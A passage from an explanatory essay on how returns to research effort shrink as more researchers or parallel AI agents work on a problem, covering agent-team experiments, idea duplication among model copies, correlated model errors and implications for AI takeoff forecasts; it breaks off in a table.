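| 0.2 | 1.38 times | 8.7 months | 1.11 times |
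| 0.5 | 2.24 times | 5.4 months | 1.29 times |
| 0.75 | 3.34 times | 3.6 months | 1.47 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 2.4 months | 1.67 times |

Keeping the five laboratories separate reduces progress least when λ is low, even though a low λ means a lot of duplication. At a low λ, extra researchers add little even to a single well-organized laboratory, so each laboratory loses little by not having the other four's staff. At λ = 1, the laboratories could have divided the work perfectly, so keeping them apart wastes four fifths of what they could have done.

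The calculation assumes that the laboratories begin with the same technology and that the merged laboratory has all their researchers and computing power. It also assumes that the same λ applies inside one laboratory and across five. A published estimate of λ for a whole field may already include duplication between rivals. A merger could reduce that duplication but would add coordination overhead.

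To achieve the full gain, the five laboratories would have to agree in advance who tries what. Publishing results would not be enough, because laboratories that had made exactly the same discoveries would have nothing to learn from each other's papers. Competing companies have much less reason to agree on how to divide the work than to publish an occasional paper. The largest laboratory also has the least to gain. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory with 40 per cent of the total effort would progress 1.6 times as fast after pooling, compared with 4.5 times for one with 5 per cent.

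### What separate laboratories add

The calculation ignores the fact that laboratories making different bets produce more between them than any one of them does alone. Suppose a major advance depends on choosing the right approach, and each laboratory backs only its favourite, which has an independent 20 per cent chance of being right. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. A merged laboratory could fund all five approaches, but its leaders might not be willing to pay for four that they considered inferior.

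Separate laboratories don't necessarily try different approaches, as the similarity of R1 and Kimi k1.5 shows. The fluid proofs were more usefully varied. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a blowup for the Euler equations with an external force, and OpenAI's agents found one without such a force, so mathematicians got two different theorems.

Rivalry can also raise effort, as in some models of patent races. OpenAI began its attempt on Navier–Stokes only after hearing the rumour, and its executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But if five laboratories shared nothing, competition would have to make each of them use five times as much effort to progress as fast as a pooled laboratory, whatever the value of λ. If half of their work already spread to the others, each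 would need to use two thirds more effort. The leading AI companies are probably closer to the second case, because so much spreads between them through people, papers and outputs, but nobody has measured the share.

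## What have experiments with many AI agents working in parallel found?

A laboratory can give the same problem to one AI agent, ten agents and a hundred, but nobody can rerun the history of a scientific field with twice as many researchers. Trammell proposed this kind of experiment to measure λ, and in autumn 2026 several research groups published results from similar experiments. A computer can automatically score most of their tasks, such as making code run faster on a particular chip.

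### Sooner, better or more expensive

More agents could finish a task sooner, reach a better result or use more computing power in total. λ describes the speedup. N agents reach a given result N^λ times as fast as one agent, so they use N^(1 − λ) times as many agent-hours.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Understanding AI, he considers this "very much in line" with economists' estimates for human teams. The table gives a team's speed and total work, relative to a single agent, at both ends of his range.

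| Agents | Speed, λ = 0.5 | Agent-hours, λ = 0.5 | Speed, λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 631 | 16 |

The similarity to human teams may be partly a coincidence, because many estimates for people include losses from patent races and secrecy, which don't affect agents working for one company. λ could also rise as training improves. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's work on agent teams, has said that earlier models learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models in groups that can exchange messages and work toward a shared goal.

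### How much time larger teams save

Anthropic tested teams of different numbers of agents for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks. According to Understanding AI's summary of the results, performance improved much more from one agent to ten than it did beyond ten. After two hours, a team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

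At λ = 0.5, ten agents would need a little over six hours to match what 100 agents achieve in two. But the smaller teams would also catch up if every team were approaching the highest possible score, so their catching up is weak evidence about λ. A better test is to compare how long each team takes to reach the same score.

The best published data on AI agents working in parallel come from *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026). In the system it describes, an AI advisor reads a summary of all the experiments so far and assigns the next ones to a group of AI workers. The researchers gave groups of different sizes the same budget of one billion tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, to speed up a program for a simulated processor. The score is the number of processor cycles the program needs, so lower is better.

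| Workers | Hours to use the whole budget | Cycles after a quarter of the budget | Cycles at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,151 | 1,109 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,149 | 1,112 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,488 | 1,113 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,325 | 1,107 |

All four groups finished with almost the same result, and fifteen workers reached it 6.6 times as fast as one. If L is the number of workers, this speedup gives a λ of 0.70, at the top of Ord's range. Most of the loss came between seven and fifteen workers, where λ is only 0.28, compared with 0.86 between one and seven.

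If L is instead the number of tokens used per hour, λ is about 1, because every group needed the same number of tokens to reach the same result. The fifteen workers wasted no tokens, but they lost time, possibly because the system plans in rounds and workers who finish early may have to wait. Using fifteen would therefore have been no worse for a company that cares about its bill rather than the number of agents.

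This result comes mostly from single runs of one task, and the same experiment on four larger programming projects gave erratic scores. On one of them, three workers scored 45, seven scored 18 and fifteen scored 38. Variation that large between runs could hide a substantial benefit or harm from adding workers.

Two comparisons in *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) also suggest that a team can save time without costing more. In one, a team and a single agent tried to speed up a program that runs a language model on Mac computers. The team spent $200 in 8 hours and the single agent spent the same amount in 20 hours, with similar results. In the remaining 12 hours, the team spent another $309 and raised its improvement from 5.6 to 8.3 per cent. In the other comparison, on code for a graphics chip, the team had made the code 2.13 times as fast after each side had spent $300, compared with 1.65 times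 for the single agent.

### Ten small teams or one large one

A laboratory with a hundred agents could also run them independently and keep the best result, or divide them into several teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 12 tasks, from chip code to formal mathematical proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours and ran the same small open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Team members could read and post on a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work.

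Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent. On all four, the team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64, and on two it also did worse than the best of 100 independent agents.

Small teams do well because cooperation raises the average result, and having several teams still gives several results to choose from. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, one agent averaged 52.1, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of a hundred agents should score about 82 and the best of ten teams about 92. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it needs a much higher average than a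 team of ten to match the best of ten teams.

The evidence against very large teams is weaker than the evidence for small ones. Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger sizes only one to five times. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read, so a better forum might have helped these teams. They also ran only 10 or 11 teams of ten per task, so each "best of ten" reflects little more than one batch.

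*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley, found an even larger benefit from cooperation. The researchers tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. A team of three solved as many games as 13 independent agents, and a team of five solved as many as 33. The teams also solved one game that no agent solved alone. Understanding AI describes this work as a challenge to the view that more agents only deliver the same result sooner.

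The multiples of 4.3 and 6.6 partly reflect how little each additional independent attempt adds. If 5 independent agents would solve 50 per cent of the games and 33 would solve 55 per cent, a team of five that solved 55 per cent would match 33 independent agents but solve only a tenth more games than 5 independent agents. Park and colleagues also found that communication helps only after an initial period in which the agents spend effort on coordination. They leave open whether it would help when feedback is rare, unreliable or subjective, as it often is in research.

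*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no clear benefit from using a team of agents. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher than a single agent, a difference well within chance. With two to three times as much computing power, the team only tied. But its members had fixed roles, such as planning and carrying out the plan, so the experiment tested whether splitting up one attempt helps. It doesn't show what happens when several agents each try their own approach and share what they learn.

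### Single agents that stop trying

Teams look better in some of these comparisons because a single agent makes poor use of extra time. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that one agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents cooperating for 6 hours, which is also 12 agent-hours, scored 5.4 points higher than one agent did in 6 hours. Taken literally, this implies a λ above 1, since two agents achieved more in 6 hours than one did in 12.

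Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that as an agent's record of its own attempts grows, the agent makes smaller changes and reasons less about each one. In three single-agent runs on a version of the simulated-processor task, 532 of 763 turns produced no new program, and these turns used two thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent just said that it could make no further progress. One agent called 1,710 cycles the practical limit, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team got down to 1,077.

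Tan and colleagues propose that agents periodically forget everything except the best solution so far. To test this, they took agents that had stalled on a programming-contest problem and gave each one 30 more attempts, either with or without its history.

| Agents | Gain with history | Gain after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| A team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

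Forgetting also cut the cost by 38 to 49 per cent, because a model has less text to process when it starts afresh. The gains varied a lot between the three runs of each kind, so the differences between the rows are uncertain. But forgetting helped even the single agent, which had no other agents' work to duplicate. A fair estimate of λ therefore requires a single agent that stays productive, and several of the comparisons above may not have had one.

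### Two agents, the same feature, two minutes apart

The clearest record of agents repeating each other's work comes from a run that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a program that reads XML files, in a low-level programming language. They used CORAL, a system in which agents choose their own experiments and share their results and notes.

Agent A added a check to the program and raised the best score. Agent B started from this version, and both agents then chose the same feature to add next. Agent A submitted it first, and agent B submitted a nearly identical version two minutes later, with the same name for one of the functions. Agent B had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before agent A's submission appeared.

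Both agents noticed the overlap. Agent B then posted a note claiming the next feature so the others wouldn't duplicate it. But agent A hadn't checked for notes since agent B posted this one, and it built the same feature. Within 13 minutes the two agents had built two features twice, and neither second version raised the best score.

The agents could see in the shared log what others had finished, but not what they were about to try. Claiming a task prevents duplication only if the others read the claim before they start. A system that forced agents to reserve a task before working on it would probably have prevented both duplications. The crystallographers' informal rule against starting on a protein that somebody else was working on served the same purpose.

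Zhang and colleagues also found duplication when they withheld the advisor's instructions. The advisor had proposed a different task for each of three workers, but when the workers chose for themselves, they all wrote code for the same feature. None of them improved the score. The workers also converged on a single feature in both repeat runs, perhaps because copies of one model that see the same code tend to generate the same next idea.

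These cases don't show how common duplication is, because Zhang and colleagues picked them as illustrations. The average effect of removing the instructions is better evidence. On the processor task, removing them reduced further progress by an average of 10 per cent from one starting point and 46 per cent from another. On libexpat, the average reductions were 84 and 53 per cent. Some of this loss may have come from agents choosing worse tasks rather than repeating work.

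### Sharing, specialists and managers

Results are mixed on whether sharing more information helps agents, as it should if they repeat each other's work because they don't know enough about it. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents write fast code for graphics chips under three conditions: working independently, sharing what they learned, and sharing while following different research approaches. The experiment covered four tasks with each of two OpenAI models, and seven of the eight task-model combinations produced working code.

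Sharing alone gave faster code than working independently in five of the seven cases. In the other two, both with the weaker model, the code was 13 and 31 per cent slower. Sharing combined with different approaches gave the fastest code in all seven. Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once, but if the three methods were equally good, a given method would come first in all seven only about once in 2,200 tries. They didn't test different approaches without sharing, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

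Sharing can hurt because one agent's mistaken idea spreads to the rest, or because everyone copies whichever agent is ahead instead of trying something else. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a leader agent pass an unsolved problem to at most one other agent, and spread a finding widely only when there was new evidence for it. Wang and colleagues saw similar copying in their forum, where six of eight teammates in one run resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads progress quickly in a team of ten, but if a team of 100 converges on one solution, most of its members' effort is wasted.

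Researchers disagree about whether an agent team needs a manager. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than independent agents on three tasks. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, less than the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. But in *Stateless Language Agents*, an advisor that assigned all the work improved results in every comparison and used less than 0.6 per cent of the tokens.

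In both systems the workers communicated only through the manager, so a lack of direct contact can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' manager had to collect reports from its workers, who waited for it. Zhang and colleagues' advisor ran a stronger model, started afresh each round, and received an automatic summary of every experiment and its score. A manager seems to help if it is capable and well informed and doesn't keep the workers waiting.

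### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The type of task may matter more than how the team is organized. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 configurations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

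Each action in the planning task changes what the player can do next, so a second agent had little to do (serial depth), and discussion used up effort (coordination overhead). The models are more than a year old, and later ones may lose less to coordination.

Searching software for security flaws is close to the opposite extreme, because a large program has many places to look. Anthropic let a coordinated group of agents run for a long time and found that they kept discovering new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate per token. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each one was valid and new. The constant rate suggests that the remaining flaws weren't getting much harder to find, which is evidence about β, but measuring λ would require comparing groups of different sizes.

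Some AI research tasks are easier to split among parallel agents than others. With enough chips, testing a hundred settings for a training run can be divided almost perfectly, but choosing what to investigate after seeing the results cannot.

### Naam's argument that returns are logarithmic

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that these experiments undermine forecasts in which millions of AI researchers make AI improve explosively. He accepts that larger teams work faster, but thinks they help much less with solving harder problems. He also thinks the best evidence shows that gains grow logarithmically with team size, or more slowly.

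With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points, whereas with a constant λ it multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor. If returns to the number of researchers are logarithmic, better software eventually can't supply enough extra researchers to keep up with the rising difficulty of research, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

The flattening of test scores is weak evidence for this, because most tests have a maximum score. Suppose a team's output, W, is √N times the hours it works, so λ is exactly 0.5, and its score is 100 · W/(W + 10), which can approach 100 but never reach it.

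| Agents | Score after 2 hours | Score after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 67 |
| 10 | 39 | 86 |
| 100 | 67 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 98 |

After 20 hours, the first tenfold increase in agents adds 20 points, the second adds 9, and the third adds 3, so the returns look weaker than logarithmic. Yet a hundred agents always reach a given score ten times as fast as one agent. The table also resembles the results for Claude Opus 5.5, where 100 agents led after two hours and smaller teams caught up later.

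Even without a maximum score, comparing results after a fixed time doesn't measure λ. If a team works long enough to improve a technology far beyond its starting level, the knowledge production function implies that the final level is roughly proportional to L^(λ/β). That exponent is r, not λ, so returns can look poor even if the agents never get in each other's way.

That distinction only partly defends the forecasts Naam criticizes, because they also depend on r. If neither extra agents nor extra time solves harder problems, a low λ isn't the main obstacle, but progress is still unlikely to accelerate. The experiments can't settle whether AI progress will accelerate, because a program for a simulated processor can get only so fast, whereas AI research has no such obvious limit, and researchers who exhaust one problem can move to another. A company with 10,000 agents could also split them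 among a thousand projects if it had enough good projects and enough chips for the experiments.

Another of Naam's figures comes from actual research at OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1, far below Ord's range. But OpenAI may have used the tokens for many things besides experiments, such as writing code and checking results, and a shortage of chips could have limited the number of experiments whatever the agents did. The count of experiments also doesn't measure any improvement in their quality.

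Naam's strongest point is that nobody has shown that large teams produce new concepts. All the experiments described here used tasks with a quick, reliable score, so agents could easily recognize and build on each other's progress. Teams may do worse on problems where finding out whether an idea was good takes months. Understanding AI argues the opposite for AI research, much of which consists of long tasks whose progress researchers can check along the way. On such tasks, λ may be higher than Ord's estimate.

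### Did OpenAI need 10,000 agents?

The largest known use of an agent team in research is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which around 10,000 agents ran in parallel for 88 hours, according to Naam. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. Brown has said he has no evidence that the proof required that many agents. He thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hasn't tried it because such runs are very expensive.

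If we assume that λ stays constant over this range, we can estimate how long the smaller team would have taken.

| λ | Time for 1,000 agents | Agent-hours, compared with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 days | 32% |
| 0.7 | 18 days | 50% |
| 1 | 37 days | 100% |

At λ = 0.5, OpenAI would have saved about two thirds of the agent-hours by waiting eight more days. That saving might not have been worth the delay, because OpenAI had heard a rumour of a rival proof. The calculation assumes that every agent worked on Navier–Stokes throughout, but OpenAI at first spread its agents across several problems.

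Brown gives most of the credit to the model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and suggests he may mean that a single agent would eventually have found the proof too. That would have taken about a year at λ = 0.5 and more than six years at λ = 0.7, assuming the agent didn't stall, as the agents that Tan and colleagues studied did.

A better model and a larger team can partly substitute for each other. Wang and colleagues compared teams of their small model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, at the same total cost. On four of the eight tasks with enough data, the small model's teams beat five agents of the stronger model. On one of these four, a formal proof in mathematics, the stronger model scored 47.9, and the small model needed eighty agents to score 52.0.

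## Would AI researchers with shared weights duplicate more or less than people?

The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes equations all ran the same internal model. Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. No human team is this uniform, which is one reason a λ estimated from people may not apply to AI. Copies should lose less than people to training newcomers, secrecy and rivalry, but they are more likely to have the same idea at the same time and to make the same mistake.

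### What copies could avoid

New copies need no training because, as Trammell notes, they can begin with identical weights and contexts (the text a model is working from) instead of spending years in education. In the earlier example of Brooks's law, hiring five programmers made a project ten days late because experienced colleagues had to train them. Five copies of an equally able programmer would have let the team finish about twenty days early.

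This works only if somebody has written down what a newcomer needs to know, and reading it takes time. Suppose an agent can read a million tokens an hour, and each agent adds 1,000 tokens an hour to a common log. Keeping up with the log would take a tenth of each agent's time on a team of 100, and all of it on a team of 1,000. Large teams therefore need summaries or a way to search the log, and either can miss something important.

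A shared log can also include failures, which people rarely publish. Agents record every dead end by default, so the next agent doesn't have to rediscover it. But the log doesn't prevent duplication unless agents check it at the right moment, and the agents that built the same feature two minutes apart also had a shared log.

Copies that belong to one company have no careers to protect and don't need to publish first, so they have no reason to hide results or to rush, as structural biologists do when they fear losing a race. But rival companies would still race each other, and training could bring back rivalry within a company if it rewarded each agent for its own results instead of the team's. For agents with different owners, Oyama and colleagues propose a shared record with rewards for intermediate results. When one agent reproduces another's result, both receive a reward.

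Removing the desire for credit also removes a reason to try different approaches. In the earlier example based on Kitcher's argument, that desire led two of twenty researchers to try the approach less likely to work, which halved the group's chance of failure. Twenty copies that all picked the more promising approach would lose this benefit, so removing competition helps only if something else divides the work.

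Copies also avoid the problem of weaker recruits, as long as the company has enough chips. If it runs short, it may have to use a smaller model or give each copy less time to think. But because copies are equally able, they lack one benefit of large human groups, which are more likely to include somebody exceptional.

Copying does nothing about serial depth. A thousand copies have to wait just as long as one for a training run to finish.

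### How many different ideas does one model have?

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. They counted an idea as a duplicate if a text-similarity program scored it above 0.8 against any earlier idea, where identical texts score 1. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and by the end almost no new ones were appearing. If the model had only 200 equally likely ideas per topic, λ would be practically zero after 4,000 attempts.

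This result is two years old, and the method of counting may have exaggerated the repetition, because an idea counted as new only if it differed from every earlier one. If the program wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of different ideas, even an original idea has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false match when compared with 3,000 earlier ones.

Expert reviewers rated the model's individual ideas as more novel than ideas that human experts wrote for the study, with averages of 5.6 and 4.8 out of 10. But an idea can seem new when judged by itself even if the model produces many others like it.

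Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models repeat each other as well as themselves. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of phone cases.

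In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores are high partly because all the answers respond to the same request. A metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short texts about time. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The answers therefore still show some repetition, but much less than the original comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggested.

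Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80 per cent compared it to a river. People might choose rivers just as often, since the comparison is ancient, but neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of the answers they received came from language models.

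When one idea is very common, many attempts repeat it, but further attempts can still produce the others. Suppose each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of producing the most common idea and a 1 per cent chance of producing each of twenty others. Collecting ten different ideas then takes about 60 attempts, compared with 13 if all 21 ideas were equally likely.

### Research ideas compared with human papers

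In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied research ideas, which are more relevant here than metaphors. They compared human papers with 219,655 ideas that AI agents generated in 155 research areas. The agents used five models and five systems for developing ideas, and each run started from five published papers. Within a research area, the AI ideas were on average 7.5 per cent closer to each other than the human papers were. Only 10.5 per cent of the AI ideas included a research question that wasn't in the starting papers, while 90 per cent introduced a new method.

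Part of the 7.5 per cent may come from the design of the study. An idea based on five papers will tend to fall between them, so a collection of such ideas would be less spread out than the papers even if people had come up with the ideas. Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. But the later papers needed to cite only one of the five, which gave their authors more freedom.

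Four of the five models were small. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the largest gap in variety compared with people, which is weak evidence against the hope that more capable models will automatically be more varied.

AI agents may also repeat what people would have tried. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. With only two papers, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that adding AI agents to a human field might produce less variety than you would expect from their number.

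Copies can still make discoveries. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an unreleased version of Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents while working on the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a much stronger partial result than anyone had before. Even if only one in twenty of its initial ideas was distinct, as in the 2024 study, it had about thirty distinct ideas.

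### When copies make the same mistake

Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from Writer, a company with no publicly known connection to Google's model, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more often when they were wrong, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

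Shared failures lower λ even if copies choose their problems as people do. In the earlier model with one researcher per idea, a 10 per cent success rate raised λ from 0.58 to 0.95, but only because each attempt succeeded or failed independently. If copies that attempt the same problem all succeed or all fail together, a second copy adds nothing and λ falls back to 0.58. Real copies are somewhere between these two cases, because their output is partly random and a later attempt may succeed where an earlier one failed.

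Copies may also reject the same good idea. If ten people each have an independent 70 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing an idea, the chance that at least one will pursue it is 97 per cent. If ten copies always judge alike, the chance is only 30 per cent. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study with two unpublished papers, reports that both runs dropped their most ambitious targets within a day. The agents often rejected promising directions after testing them on poor or artificial data. The researchers saw similar failures when they repeated one of the tests with another company's model.

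For the same reason, copies are poor at checking each other's work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models judged about 1,000 items, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

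### Giving each copy a different starting point

The best evidence that copies can avoid repeating each other comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the AI safety problem of training a capable model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. A score of 0 means the capable model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting earlier methods.

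In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight to give each piece of training data. This team scored 0.97 after five days. The agents in the other team chose their own directions and soon settled on a few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

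The comparison has only one team on each side. The directions came from people and may have helped because they were good rather than because they were different from one another. Giving all nine agents the same good direction would help separate these explanations.

Letting the model choose the directions may not work as well. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but many also involved self-training. More sampling and debate reduced this bias but did not remove it. A manager that runs the same model as its workers may therefore assign them similar tasks.

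General instructions to be original have a weaker effect. Agent Laboratory, one of the five systems that Tang and Yang tested, tells its agents to propose something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the farthest from the starting papers but the closest to each other. We would expect this if copies that try to be different all depart from those papers in the same way, though other differences between the systems could also explain it.

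Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar result with metaphors. One prompt told the model to consider what most models would write and then choose something else. Among answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

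More specific prompts may do better. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found in early trials that changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research agents did, although AI reviewers rated the final papers low on novelty. A prompt in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has an agent list assumptions that everyone else relies on, starting with the one closest to its own recent failure, and then challenge them. Agents that failed in different ways should then try different directions.

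### Mixing models or training them to differ

Using several models instead of one reduces duplication a little. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models were farther apart than ideas from the same model, but still closer together than human papers. Mixing models closed less than half of the gap between same-model ideas and human papers.

A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

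At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a mixed team might do very well on problems where it can check the answers. But this is weak evidence that the models know different things, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also change how they train models, so that variety doesn't depend on users choosing the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the *Artificial Hivemind* paper doesn't show that any change in training would work. Some training may reduce variety, as earlier results on reinforcement learning suggest.

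Training agents for variety may be worthwhile even if it makes each one somewhat worse. If training reduced the correlation between a hundred copies' attempts from 0.75, as in the earlier example, to 0.25, the best attempt would be 2.17 standard deviations above the average instead of 1.25. The team would benefit as long as the training lowered average quality by less than 0.9 standard deviations and somebody could recognize the best attempt.

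### Sharing prevents repetition but encourages copying

A log of what others have tried can both discourage and encourage duplication. An agent that sees that a colleague has already tested a method has a reason to try something else, but it also has a reason to copy the method if the log shows that it scored well.

Suppose method A quickly reaches a score of 0.6 and then stalls, while method B does badly for two days before overtaking it. Agents that compare scores after the first day will all move to A. If they had worked separately, they would have repeated more experiments, but some might have stayed with B long enough to find that it was better.

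Something like this may have happened when Wen and colleagues ran agents without assigning them directions. The agents crowded onto a few methods, even though they could read each other's findings on a forum. But copies of one model might have chosen those methods without the forum too. They also compared three ways of sharing findings, and giving every agent a full copy to browse worked best, but they didn't compare these with a team that shared nothing.

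Assigning agents different directions seems to preserve the benefits of sharing while limiting copying. In the earlier experiment on code for graphics chips, agents did best when they combined sharing with different approaches. A team could also share plans and failures immediately but hold back high scores until every approach has had a fair trial. This would prevent some repetition without drawing everyone to the early leader, but agents would have to wait longer to build on a good result.

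### Systems built to differ

Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks the sameness of current models is a severe limitation, but expects AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can change an artificial neural network much more than anyone can change a brain. Agents that keep learning from their work might also diverge without anybody planning it, as scientists on the two sides of the First World War did.

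This is plausible, but it is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Greater variety would also remove some of the advantages of copies. A copy can easily continue another copy's unfinished work because it starts with the same knowledge. Agents with different training would have to explain more to each other, as human specialists do, so some of the coordination overhead would return.

Whether copies of a current model would duplicate more work than people probably depends on whether anyone divides up the work. Copies that choose their own directions are likely to duplicate more than the same number of people would. Copies that receive different directions and check a common log before starting may duplicate less. Researchers could test this directly by giving people and copies the same open problem and counting the distinct approaches each group tried.

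The table shows how each loss would probably change if AI agents replaced the same number of equally able people.

| Mechanism | Copies of a current model | Future systems built to differ | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Much smaller loss | Smaller loss | Strong for current models |
| Weaker recruits | No loss if there are enough chips | Depends on how able each version is | Strong for current models |
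| Races and secrecy | Smaller within a company, similar between companies | The same as for copies | Moderate, mostly from studies of people |
| Having the same ideas | Larger, unless agents receive different directions | Possibly smaller | Moderate for current models, speculative for future ones |
| Making the same mistakes | Probably larger | Possibly smaller | Strong that models share errors, weak on how much this slows research |
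| Coordination overhead | Probably smaller, but agents may copy each other too much | Larger than for copies | Mixed |
| Serial depth | No change | No change | Strong, because copying doesn't shorten any step |

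## How much does the parallelization penalty change forecasts of AI takeoff?

The value of λ strongly affects how much progress would speed up if AI suddenly multiplied a laboratory's research workforce, and forecasters have used values from 0.6 to 1.4. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends less directly on λ and mostly on whether working in parallel reduces AI systems' productivity more or less than it reduces people's.

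### When past growth determines r

When AI does the research on fixed hardware, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Forecasters usually estimate r from past growth, without knowing λ. β must then equal λ/r, so the exponent becomes

λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, this is positive for every λ above zero, so a lower λ can't turn acceleration into a slowdown. It does make both the initial jump and the later acceleration smaller.

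The table assumes that r is 1.5, that research labour suddenly rises a thousandfold, and that software efficiency had been doubling every six months until then. It does not account for any shortage of chips.

| λ | Initial jump in the pace of progress | Software doublings needed to double the pace again | Time for ten software doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 3 | 17 hours |
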